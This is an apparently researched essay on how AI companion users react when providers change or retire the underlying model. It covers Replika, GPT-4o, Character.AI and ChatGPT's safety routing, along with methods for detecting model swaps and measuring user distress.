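Some Replika users describe a bond as strong as a marriage. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* quotes a 66-year-old man who calls his Replika his wife and says he "cannot live a happy life without" her. De Freitas and colleagues compared such bonds with other relationships by asking 101 people recruited from Replika forums on Reddit to each rate eight relationships, including those with a colleague, a close friend, a close family member and a favourite app.

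Participants rated their satisfaction and how much they could count on the other party, then chose one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent closeness. Replika scored higher than everything except the family member on all three measures. According to the abstract, users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend, who may not be the best one. These participants were also unusual in feeling about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the human relationships in the comparison were weak.

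A second survey asked 120 users to imagine never interacting with various things again. On a 100-point scale, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected losing a favourite app or car to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, so the mourning scores seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a good product. But the participants came from Replika's official forums, where its chief executive had helped post the survey, and people are often poor at predicting their own grief.

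Psychologists disagree about whether these bonds meet attachment theory's full definition of attachment. That definition has four signs: staying close to someone, distress at separation, seeking them out for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. De Freitas argues that companion users show all four, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found the bonds personally meaningful but the evidence insufficient to establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The mourning survey covers only distress at separation, and it measured what people expected to feel.

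### What users posted after the updates

De Freitas and colleagues studied how people reacted to a real Replika update by collecting 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, and negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. No similar shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

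Software had labelled the emotions, so two of the researchers checked 100 posts it had marked as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness. Sixty attributed it to changes in the companion and 40 to having lost the companion altogether, so about a third of those sad about a change apparently still thought they had the same companion. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent, and mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

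The collection ends in February, more than three weeks before Luka restored the old companions, so it can't show whether getting them back helped. The fourfold jump in posting probably also brought in people who rarely posted before, and angry people have more reason to start posting.

The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 adds ChatGPT's change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Boles reports that it covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT ones. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss, and about 15 percent of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that such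 words are not clinical assessments and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

The two versions report similar shares of negative posts on the Replika forums after the update, but different shares before it. The preprint's daily averages imply that about 25 percent of posts were negative before the update, compared with 13 percent in the later version. The baseline matters because Boles reports a stronger shift for Replika than for ChatGPT, which would fit an app built around intimacy. With the preprint's baseline, negative posts rose by about 13 percentage points on both apps' forums. A different classifier or selection of posts may explain the discrepancy. The mental health figures, 0.65 percent and 20 percent, don't conflict because the first is a share of all posts and the second is a share of posts about loss.

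### Imagined updates

Forum posts can't show that people grieved because they thought the companion was no longer the same, so De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before, while others read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to hang out. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version.

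Without an option to return, average mourning was 8 out of 100 for an unchanged companion and 51 for a cold one. The option lowered mourning for the cold companion from 51 to 39, so most of it remained. People who had the option still rated the cold companion at 70 for identity discontinuity, compared with 23 for the unchanged one. For the unchanged companion, the option doubled mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference.

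In their statistical model, identity discontinuity accounts for nearly all of the effect of coldness on mourning and much of the drop in how highly people valued the updated product. But participants answered all these questions on the same page, so someone upset at the thought of a cold partner might agree both that she would mourn him and that he wasn't himself any more, without the belief causing the mourning.

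Another experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable.

| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands emotions and context better | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to over 8,000 other users at once and loves over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

A companion that understood its user better than before seemed much less like the same individual, but the change caused little mourning. According to the statistical model, discontinuity alone should have added about 15 points of mourning, twice the actual rise, so something else must have offset half of it, presumably that people like being understood. A user can evidently decide that her companion has become someone else and be fairly happy about it, which the word "discontinuity" tends to obscure.

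The companion that loves 600 others is a stranger case. The description doesn't mention how it treats the participant, who might notice no difference in any conversation. The participant's place in its affections had changed, and that was enough to make it seem less like the same companion.

### Trapped, possessed or moved

After the same update, some users mourn and others ask for technical help. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues trace the difference to what users think has happened. They used a language model to search five Reddit forums for posts that might concern endings. It found 86,551, and they closely read about 800 of them. Many of the posters distinguished between themselves, the companion, and the infrastructure, meaning the model and the platform that runs it.

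Users who see the companion as separate from the infrastructure may believe that an update has trapped it rather than destroyed it. One user described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and another said that a Claude upgrade had "possessed" an AI soulmate so that she could no longer speak as herself. Users may also believe that the companion can move to another platform. One who had switched to the companion app Kindroid wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid."

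This way of thinking preserves hope, which can be a problem because people who believe their companion is intact somewhere behind the filters keep trying to get it out. One user repeatedly reloaded old conversations and letters while expecting that "she will glitch, and die again", and described the cycle as an addiction. Users who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to see the relationship as over. When a companion appeared to break up with them of its own accord, they rarely tried to reverse it, apparently out of respect for its choice. Those who ended the relationship themselves found it easiest to move on.

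The pattern is looser than this suggests. The study's summary table lists repeated attempts to fix the companion as a common response even among people who thought the loss was permanent and among those who had ended the relationship themselves. Each post also captures only one moment, so a user who asks for help with settings may be mourning the companion a few days later.

A small minority didn't separate the companion from the model. One user with "an entire AI family in 4o" had concluded that its members couldn't be moved to GPT-5. In this user's view, they would keep their memories but "wouldn't be the same beings", because each numbered model is a different neural network.

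### Carrying a companion to a new model

People who do believe in moving a companion have developed a range of methods. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with companions on general-purpose chatbots, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments. They found that keeping records was central. Interviewees stored milestones, past discussions and descriptions of the companion in the chatbot's memory, Google Docs or a note-taking app. They pruned these files regularly because old information used up limited space. One interviewee kept a statement her companion had written about being "wire-borne", in case she needed to remind him who he was.

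These documents become part of the text the new model reads before it replies, so a page of the old companion's teasing makes more teasing likely. Custom instructions work the same way, and so do "anchor words", the private phrases and jokes that most interviewees repeated after an update. One post quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* recommends asking a companion to describe its own style in detail and reusing the description whenever it drifts. The poster calls this "voice DNA". Another post advises correcting the companion mid-conversation with remarks such as "Sounded like a default bot just now."

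Some users add rituals. One said a small daily ritual had brought the relationship through the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, when others "felt a cold reset". The same user also recommended making backups and telling the companion the old stories again. Retelling puts those stories back into the conversation, so it may have a technical effect as well as a comforting one.

How a companion came about affects what a user can move to another model. Some interviewees had written their companion's traits into instructions from the start, and could paste those into another service. Others preferred to discover a personality over months of conversation. One of them hesitated to control her companion at all, and writing a specification for him would have undermined what she valued about him. Another interviewee's companion was the base Claude model with no added character, so no document could reproduce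 it on a different model.

Users judge a recreated companion by how it talks. An interviewee who had moved her companion to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was satisfied that he "still says all the same things that he did on ChatGPT". Another, who had moved to Google's Gemini, thought the relationship on ChatGPT had grown organically and "had to accept that he would be a little bit different". A user in *"Death" of a Chatbot* reported having "partially" reincarnated a companion. These users seem to accept a companion that is similar but not identical, as long as it knows who they are and treats them as before.

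A companion may also lose its manner or fail to recognize the relationship. One poster in *My Boyfriend is AI* was grieving because her companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", although she knew others had managed the transfer. Another disliked a new voice's pitch and tone but added that "my companion seems to have no idea of what our relationship is". A third reported that GPT-5 had said it was a different being and wouldn't pretend otherwise. Such a statement is poor evidence that the companion has changed identity, but it can still end a user's attempt to treat the model as the same companion.

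None of this shows how often transfers work. *My Boyfriend is AI* drew on the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts, and someone whose transfer worked has more reason to write a tutorial than someone who gave up and left. Some people preferred the new model. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey was pleased that her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" on GPT-5, and she still called him "he".

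### PipSqueak 2

Character.AI kept its characters and replaced the model behind them, which makes PipSqueak 2 a cleaner example of a model swap than Replika's or OpenAI's update. Replika's changed what companions could say, and OpenAI's replaced one general-purpose assistant with another. On 28 April 2026, Character.AI announced PipSqueak 2, soon the default for free accounts, and promised better memory and stronger character consistency. It retired some older models immediately, moved others to a "Legacy" menu until about 8 May, and switched existing chats to the latest model, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports.

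Users complained that the new model repeated itself, paraphrased what they had just written and buried the dialogue in dramatic description. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, one user said it felt "lobotomized" and generic. Character.AI opened a feedback thread that drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the company released a temporary version in mid-May called PipSqueak 2 Yap, with more dialogue and lighter narration, and said it would build the best parts into the main model.

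Users with very different characters objected to the same narrator after the model changed, which suggests that a character's manner doesn't come mainly from its written description. If it did, a gruff detective should have stayed gruff and a chatty aunt chatty under the new model. The company had promised more consistent characters, and by its own measure it may have delivered them. A character can still match its description after losing the rhythm of its replies if the description didn't cover that rhythm.

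But most of the reported complaints are about bad writing rather than a particular character having died or been replaced. Many people use Character.AI for stories and roleplay, and a reader who dislikes a new author's style doesn't usually conclude that the hero is a different person. A model swap that ruins the conversation therefore needn't produce identity discontinuity, at least among people who treat the character as fiction.

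Users also had reasons besides the model to be angry. 404 Media reports that Character.AI added advertisements, usage limits, content filters and intrusive age checks over the same weeks. Someone who writes "Character ai is dead" may be complaining about any of these. The specific objections to narration and repetition are better evidence about the model, and Character.AI evidently agreed, since Yap addressed the narration.

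### Same model, same manner or same history

When users say that a companion is or isn't the same, they could mean whether it runs on the same model, behaves as it used to, or shares their history. Each interpretation fits some of the evidence.

| What happened | Same model | Same manner | Same history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika companions seemed lost when erotic roleplay ended | Fits only if Luka also changed the model | Fits | Doesn't fit |
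| Users accepted companions moved to Grok or Gemini | Doesn't fit | Mostly fits | Fits |
| A user rejected GPT-5 versions of a GPT-4o "family" with the same memories | Fits | Fits if they behaved differently | Doesn't fit |
| A glitch deleted a companion's chat, and the user was distressed that he had "no memory left" | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Users found PipSqueak 2's characters generic | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
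| A companion seemed less the same once it loved 600 others | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Changes in a companion's manner best explain why users decide it is no longer the same, and how it treats them matters much more than how it looks. This agrees with earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues draw on, in which people judged that changes to someone's morality or personality threatened that person's identity more than memory loss did. Relatives of people with dementia showed the same pattern. In another experiment in the preprint, coldness or the loss of erotic roleplay seemed more disruptive than the removal of facial expressions.

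The manner account risks explaining too much, since almost any complaint can be attributed to manner afterwards. OpenAI said that it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but the companion users Jones interviewed found that the newer models didn't communicate the same way. A defender of the account can answer that warmth is only part of manner. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed also missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, which are harder to write down or to adjust with a slider. That answer is plausible, but it makes it hard to predict which changes users will tolerate.

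Shared history seems necessary for many people but is rarely enough. Lin argued that a fresh copy of GPT-4o would have lacked the past that users had built with theirs. But the user who lost the chat history still called the companion by his name, Lior, and referred to him as "he". She wrote as if he had amnesia rather than as if he were a stranger. The GPT-5 versions of the GPT-4o family, by contrast, would have had every memory but still been strangers.

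Most users care about the model because it produces the companion's manner. If a new model reproduced that manner perfectly, people who had successfully moved a companion would have no reason to object, but the user with the GPT-4o family would still say that different beings were answering. Only that user and like-minded #keep4o posters need the original model itself. The others need something that behaves enough like it, which a provider could in principle supply after retiring the original.

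The companion with 600 loves fits none of the three, since the description leaves its manner and memories alone and presents the new abilities as an upgrade. A husband who behaved as lovingly as ever while keeping a second family wouldn't fit them either. His wife might well say that he wasn't the man she married, meaning that the relationship wasn't what she had thought. Some companion users who speak of a lost individual may mean this too. If so, a provider could preserve the model, manner and memories and still lose a user's trust by telling her something new about the companion.

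### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that much of the suffering comes from not knowing whether the companion is gone. They use the concept of *ambiguous loss*, which was developed for cases where someone is neither clearly present nor clearly absent. The concept fits well when a companion still replies but no longer seems like itself. The researchers propose that platforms design endings deliberately, based on four principles.

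- Closure: make the ending explicit and let users bring it about themselves.
- Restoration: leave room for grief while directing attention to what comes next.
- Practice: present roleplay as rehearsal for human relationships, with a clear label and an exit button.
- Relatedness: steer users towards other people, for instance by helping them write to a friend they haven't contacted for a while.

The mock-ups show the companion as a small cloud, because clouds form and disperse. When the user has made progress with people, the cloud suggests finishing and says that "the things you practiced here—they leave with you, not with me". The app then presents a short ritual and lists what the user has achieved, such as keeping up a friendship.

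Poonsiriwong and colleagues haven't tested their designs on users. When a companion proposes its own ending, someone who thinks of it as a spouse may not see that as a graduation. One poster in *My Boyfriend is AI* couldn't stop crying after an AI husband of ten months rejected a declaration of love. The proposals also assume that users have people to turn to, which the researchers acknowledge isn't true for everyone. Some users had confided in a companion about their gender or sexuality because telling anyone else felt unsafe.

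An explicit ending suits a shutdown better than a model swap. After a swap, a farewell ceremony would imply that companions were dead even when their users had successfully moved them. Other recommendations in the same paper avoid this problem. Providers could run the old and new models side by side for a time, let the companion mention the coming change in conversation, and give users their records in an open format. A user who thinks her companion can move could then compare the two versions while trying to transfer it, and one who thinks it can't would have time to say goodbye.

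## Can users detect a changed model, and what does secrecy do to trust?

Users who compare an old and a new model side by side know that there are two, but users usually have only the current companion and their memory of how it used to talk. They may think it has changed when it hasn't, as Kizuna AI's viewers did when they insisted she had a new voice, or they may miss a real change. Whether the replies have changed and whether users can tell are separate questions that need different evidence.

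Replies can also change while the model keeps its name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, which works through a problem before answering, spent on replies at two of its settings. According to OpenAI's release notes, the update also accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, which the company corrected on 4 February. On 22 January, OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. Users who complained that January that ChatGPT had become hastier or chattier could well have been right.

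### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, paid 490 people to compare the models without knowing which was which. Each evaluator wrote a message on a personal topic, such as a request for life advice or a complaint about a bad day, and got replies labelled Model A and Model B. Surge shuffled the labels for every conversation. Across 850 conversations, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent, GPT-5 in 43 percent and neither in 9 percent.

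This result doesn't show a clear preference for GPT-4o, though Surge says it does. If each conversation counts as an independent vote, evaluators with no preference would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The evaluators' comments are more informative. They found sycophancy in GPT-4o 9 percent of the time and in GPT-5 2 percent of the time. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability in a message as a friend would, while GPT-5 gave logical, well-organised advice. Evaluators thought both models sounded robotic more than half the time.

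VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a public test, built by an anonymous developer, in which visitors voted on 5, 10 or 20 pairs of replies and then learned which model they had favoured. The developer told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". That made the vote fairer but removed some of the cues a regular user would recognise. A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but they chose to post and may not represent all voters. Even 20 votes are weak evidence of one person's preference, because someone voting at random would pick GPT-4o at least 12 times about a quarter of the time.

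*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that human raters tended to prefer replies from the older GPT-3.5 to those from GPT-4o. A closer look at 60 turns suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging. Yet some people later mourned GPT-4o, so ratings by strangers are a poor guide to attachment.

All three comparisons measured preference, not detection. A user could recognise her old companion at once and still like the new one better. Surge's evaluators and the website's visitors also had no persona or shared history to recognise. To test detection, a researcher could give both models the same companion's instructions and memories, show its user pairs of replies to things she might say, and ask which came from the companion she knew. If she were guessing, she would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2 percent of the time.

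### An experiment with unannounced changes

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked people whether a model had changed, but it was a face-recognition model, not a chatbot. They gave 252 online participants portraits from the American Civil War era and had them look for other photos of the same person among a program's search results. Each participant did eight searches. The researchers used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model for each search, without telling participants which. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as last time.

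The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20, and participants could see the counts for both searches when they judged whether the model had changed. They were still right in only 48.87 percent of 1,764 comparisons. They reported a change in 57 percent of the cases where the model had changed and in 62 percent of the cases where it hadn't, so their reports were not useful evidence of a change. Yet they rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one it was. People can evidently notice that results have got better or worse and still misjudge whether the system has changed.

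Nearly every search used a different portrait, so poor results could come from a hard photo as easily as from a worse model. Chat has the same problem because conversations vary from one evening to the next. The experiment shows that people can overlook a large technical difference between models after a few minutes with each. Companion users have months of practice with one persona and may do much better.

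### Detecting a swap from samples of replies

A statistical test can show whether replies have changed, without relying on anyone's impression. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a service runs the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts to two systems many times and compares the two sets of replies. To check whether one service has changed over time, the tester needs replies collected before the suspected change.

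The comparison requires a measure of how alike two replies are. The one that worked best lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. Call this similarity *k*. The test averages it over pairs of old replies, pairs of new replies and mixed pairs, and combines the averages into a distance:

*D* = average *k*(old, old′) + average *k*(new, new′) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

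If nothing has changed, mixed pairs match about as often as the others and *D* is close to zero. Suppose two of the old Mira's replies match at 30 percent of positions on average, two of the new Mira's at 34 percent, and a mixed pair at 12 percent. Then *D* = 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.40. To check whether this could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" labels among the replies and recalculates *D*, perhaps a thousand times. If the real *D* is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the replies come from different distributions.

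With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median success rate of 77.4 percent at catching subtle alterations, such as storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. It always caught outright swaps, except between some models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies they audited. It passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.)

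Some sellers may be substituting models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered maths and science questions differently from the official ones, and a second identification method supported this result. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts used. A new model might continue Wikipedia articles just as the old one did but respond differently to news of a death.

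A user of a companion app would struggle to run this test herself. She would need many saved replies to each prompt from before the change, all produced with the same memories and instructions, but the app keeps adding memories as she talks. A new filter or a rewritten instruction would also trigger the test, so she couldn't tell whether the model was responsible. The provider can hold everything else fixed and could run the test before every update.

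One user's impression is much weaker evidence, because each evening gives her only a small sample of the model's possible replies. Suppose the old Mira opened with a joke 60 percent of the time and a new model does so 40 percent of the time. One evening without a joke is only 1.5 times as likely with the new model as with the old. A joke on four of ten evenings is 2.25 times as likely, and a joke on twenty of fifty is about 58 times as likely. Few people keep count, though, and someone who already suspects a swap will tend to remember the evenings without jokes. Forums pool many people's observations but also spread suspicion, so a hundred similar complaints aren't independent. Users' reports of drift within a single model version are a good reason to run a test, but they can't replace one.

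### Answers that users had learned to trust

Users who know that a model has changed still don't know which of its answers they can rely on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure called *compatibility*, the share of the cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model is right on 80 of 100 questions and the new one on 90, but they share only 70 right answers, compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

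| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Old model wrong** | 20 | 0 |

Compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5 percent. The new model is better overall, but ten answers that users had learned to trust are now wrong.

To find out whether such errors matter, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game with an AI adviser named Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and ignoring the advice earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average. Workers had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85 percent. Workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of mistake. If the update did introduce new kinds, they scored lower than they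 would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent this. In a simulated update to a program that predicts hospital deaths, the new version performed better overall but got right only 40 percent of the cases its predecessor had got right. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to the training objective and found that developers could make an update somewhat more compatible with the old version with little loss of accuracy, although the loss grew beyond a certain point.

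A persona's manner has no answer key, but the user could judge which replies sound right. Dana could read the old and new Mira's replies to the same 100 messages, without knowing which model wrote each one, and mark those that sound like Mira. If she marks 90 of the old replies, and 81 of the new replies to those same 90 messages, compatibility of manner is 81 ÷ 90, or 90 percent. Each model should answer every message several times, because a single odd reply may be chance.

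That 90 percent could be very misleading. All nine failures might be replies about Jo's illness, where a reply that sounds wrong would hurt most, so the measure should give more weight to the conversations Dana cares about. Another user might care only about the jokes. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted updates to individual users of prediction systems, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 percent on average and by up to 300 percent for certain users. Nobody has shown that this would work for a companion's sense of humour.

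A provider also has to decide which of the old model's traits to keep. Bansal and colleagues note that training a new model simply to imitate the old one nudges it towards the old one's mistakes, so their main penalty applies only where the old model was right. For a companion, that would mean keeping the teasing and dropping the flattery. But Dana might mark the flattery as in character, so the provider can't rely on her judgement alone.

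### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered a change that OpenAI had only partly announced. They already had reason to be suspicious because GPT-5 had launched in August with a router that chose a model for each query, and Platformer reported complaints about this invisible choice. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the launch "a product and trust crisis".

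On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an account by the user lex-au, says that someone posted technical data on X on 27 September showing that prompts were going to an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety.

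OpenAI's Nick Turley then confirmed the test and said it was triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder noted, covers much more than acute distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, 0.03 percent suggest heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01 percent suggest psychosis or mania. Together these are less than one message in a thousand, so a router that flagged only these messages, without error, would rarely affect most users.

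Routers make mistakes, however. OpenAI says its own measurements must tolerate some false alarms to find such rare conversations. If a router wrongly flagged just 1 percent of ordinary messages, false alarms would outnumber real cases by more than ten to one. Many of the people affected would not have been in distress, though noticing the change might upset them.

Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying users were furious about safety routing, which they couldn't turn off. It also wasn't clear when the routing happened. One user complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

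OpenAI had a reasonable case for the routing itself. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The updated model began rolling out on 3 October, and from then ChatGPT sent sensitive messages to it unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. The results therefore don't cover the replies that angered people in September.

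OpenAI's disclosure was weaker. It had published the general plan, so the routing was only partly secret, but it hadn't told users how broad the trigger was or marked the affected replies. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But a user has to suspect a switch before she can ask, and because the routing works message by message, a calm question about which model is active might go to her usual model. A small label on each rerouted reply would have avoided this problem.

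OpenAI also made a later routing change quietly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed automatic model selection for free users and those on the $5 plan. The change affected the general router for harder questions, not the safety system.

### Alexa+

Amazon was much more open about replacing the system behind Alexa, its voice assistant. In February 2025 it announced Alexa+, a version built on large language models. People could still address it as "Alexa", often through a speaker they already owned, but they could tell from the plus sign and the publicity that the system was new. If their kitchen timer then stopped working properly, they would know to suspect the new system.

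She couldn't tell from the new name which old commands would still work. A household that uses Alexa mainly for timers and lights gains little from better conversation if the lights become less reliable. Alexa+ is a poor test of whether openness preserves trust, because Amazon announced the new system and changed the assistant's abilities and way of talking at the same time. Anyone who trusted it less afterwards could have been reacting to any of these.

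### Trust in the persona and trust in the provider

Dana trusts Mira to reply in certain ways, such as teasing her and giving sensible advice about Jo. Her trust in the provider concerns how the company behaves, including whether it will tell her when it changes Mira. The provider can lose her trust even if every reply was good. The user who complained of "UI theater" objected to a menu that no longer determined which model answered, and would have had the same complaint if the substitute had been excellent. A provider can also keep a user's trust by warning her about a new model, even if she then dislikes it.

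Secrecy has a downside even if nobody discovers the change. Dana may keep relying on Mira's advice about Jo because it was sound last year, although a different model now gives it. She is like the workers whose adviser had started making new mistakes, except that nobody corrects her after each round.

### Can an announcement cause the loss?

A provider might reply that announcing a change is what upsets people. If users can't tell the new model from the old, a notice could make them grieve over a difference they would never have noticed.

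Some evidence supports this. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to imagine an update to an AI companion. Offering a way back to the earlier version increased mourning even when the companion hadn't changed, though mourning stayed low. But all the participants had read about an update, so the experiment tested the effect of the offer, not the effect of announcing an update.

Expectations can affect how people experience software. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants expected to do better with a sham system that supposedly adapted to their physiology, and this expectation persisted after they used it. Negative descriptions have less predictable effects. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people performed better with a fake AI even when researchers had told them to expect it to be poor. Neither experiment involved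 an AI companion or a model update.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users conclude they have lost the original when several characteristic details no longer fit the companion they know and they can't reconcile the mismatch. This suggests how a notice might do harm. Dana might put a stiff, polite evening down to chance until a notice told her the model was new. But a notice could also help by explaining coldness that she might otherwise take as rejection.

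The evidence is limited because none of these experiments varied what people were told about a real update to a companion. A direct test would divide consenting users into four groups and swap the model for two of them. Researchers would then tell one swapped group and one unswapped group that a swap had happened. If people who heard about a swap that never happened mourned as much as those who got a new model, the announcement would be causing most of the harm. Researchers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards, and some participants might not believe them.

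Even if notices cause some distress, hiding changes is a poor remedy. Some users care which model answers them, as those who wanted GPT-4o itself did, and their distress would be about something true that matters to them. Secrecy also leaves users no reason to believe a provider that says nothing has changed. Mohanty's participants reported a change more often than not when there had been none, and companion users will probably raise some false alarms too. A provider that has disclosed every earlier change can expect users to believe it when it tells them the model is the same.

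Providers could list every change in a public log and interrupt a conversation with a notice only when their own before-and-after tests show that a persona's replies have shifted noticeably. OpenAI's release notes are a partial version of such a log, but they appear outside the chat and can come late. For example, OpenAI cut thinking time on 10 January, but the entry about it is dated 4 February.

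## How much harm a change does, and whether notice and support reduce it

Whether an announcement is worth the upset it causes depends on how badly the change would have hurt users anyway. Some users have described losing a companion as heartbreak or a death, but their accounts don't show how common severe distress is or how long it lasts. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do and colleagues, September 2026), the widest attempt to measure this distress, compared the language on companion forums before and after 19 changes by providers.

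### Thirty disruptions and four risks

To find cases, Do and colleagues started with 152 Google Play apps that people could use for companionship and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. They searched for changes to these apps that had disrupted existing relationships, then searched separately for services that had already closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and judged whether each of four risks was present in each disruption.

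- Relational discontinuity: the change removed or severely restricted something people used to keep up the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.
- Population vulnerability: it directly affected a group such as children or people with a mental health condition.
- Communication deficit: the provider didn't adequately explain beforehand what would change and when.
- Transition-support deficit: the provider offered no practical help, such as a chat export, temporary access to the old model or a refund. An apology doesn't count as help.

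| What the provider did | Disruptions | Relational discontinuity | Vulnerable group | No adequate notice | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a companion, model or service | 11 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Changed the model behind the companion | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Removed a feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut how much users could chat, or how long chats were kept | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Narrowed what users could say or receive | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
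| Closed one way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 9 | 20 | 22 |

Two researchers coded the disruptions separately, and their codes mostly matched. But yes-or-no codes are crude, since a provider that gave a week's notice can get the same code as one that gave three months.

### Measuring distress in seven million posts

Nineteen of the disruptions had a clear date and a busy enough forum to study. Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it began. They used existing software to label each post as expressing anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness, or none of these. To measure grief, they used a word list that scores how positive and how emotionally aroused the language is.

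A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a forum may already have been getting gloomier. The researchers therefore used an *interrupted time-series model*, which extends the earlier trend past the disruption and measures how far the later posts depart from it. For a single disruption, the model is roughly:

*η* = *α* + *βt* + *λx* + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*)

Here *η* is the expected level of a kind of language, such as suicidal expression, on day *t*, and day 0 is when the disruption began. *α* is the forum's usual level, and *βt* continues its earlier trend. *λx* adjusts for how the same kind of language changed that day in three other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. *D* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from then on, so the last two terms apply only from day 0. *θ* is the immediate jump, and *ψ* is the change in slope afterwards.

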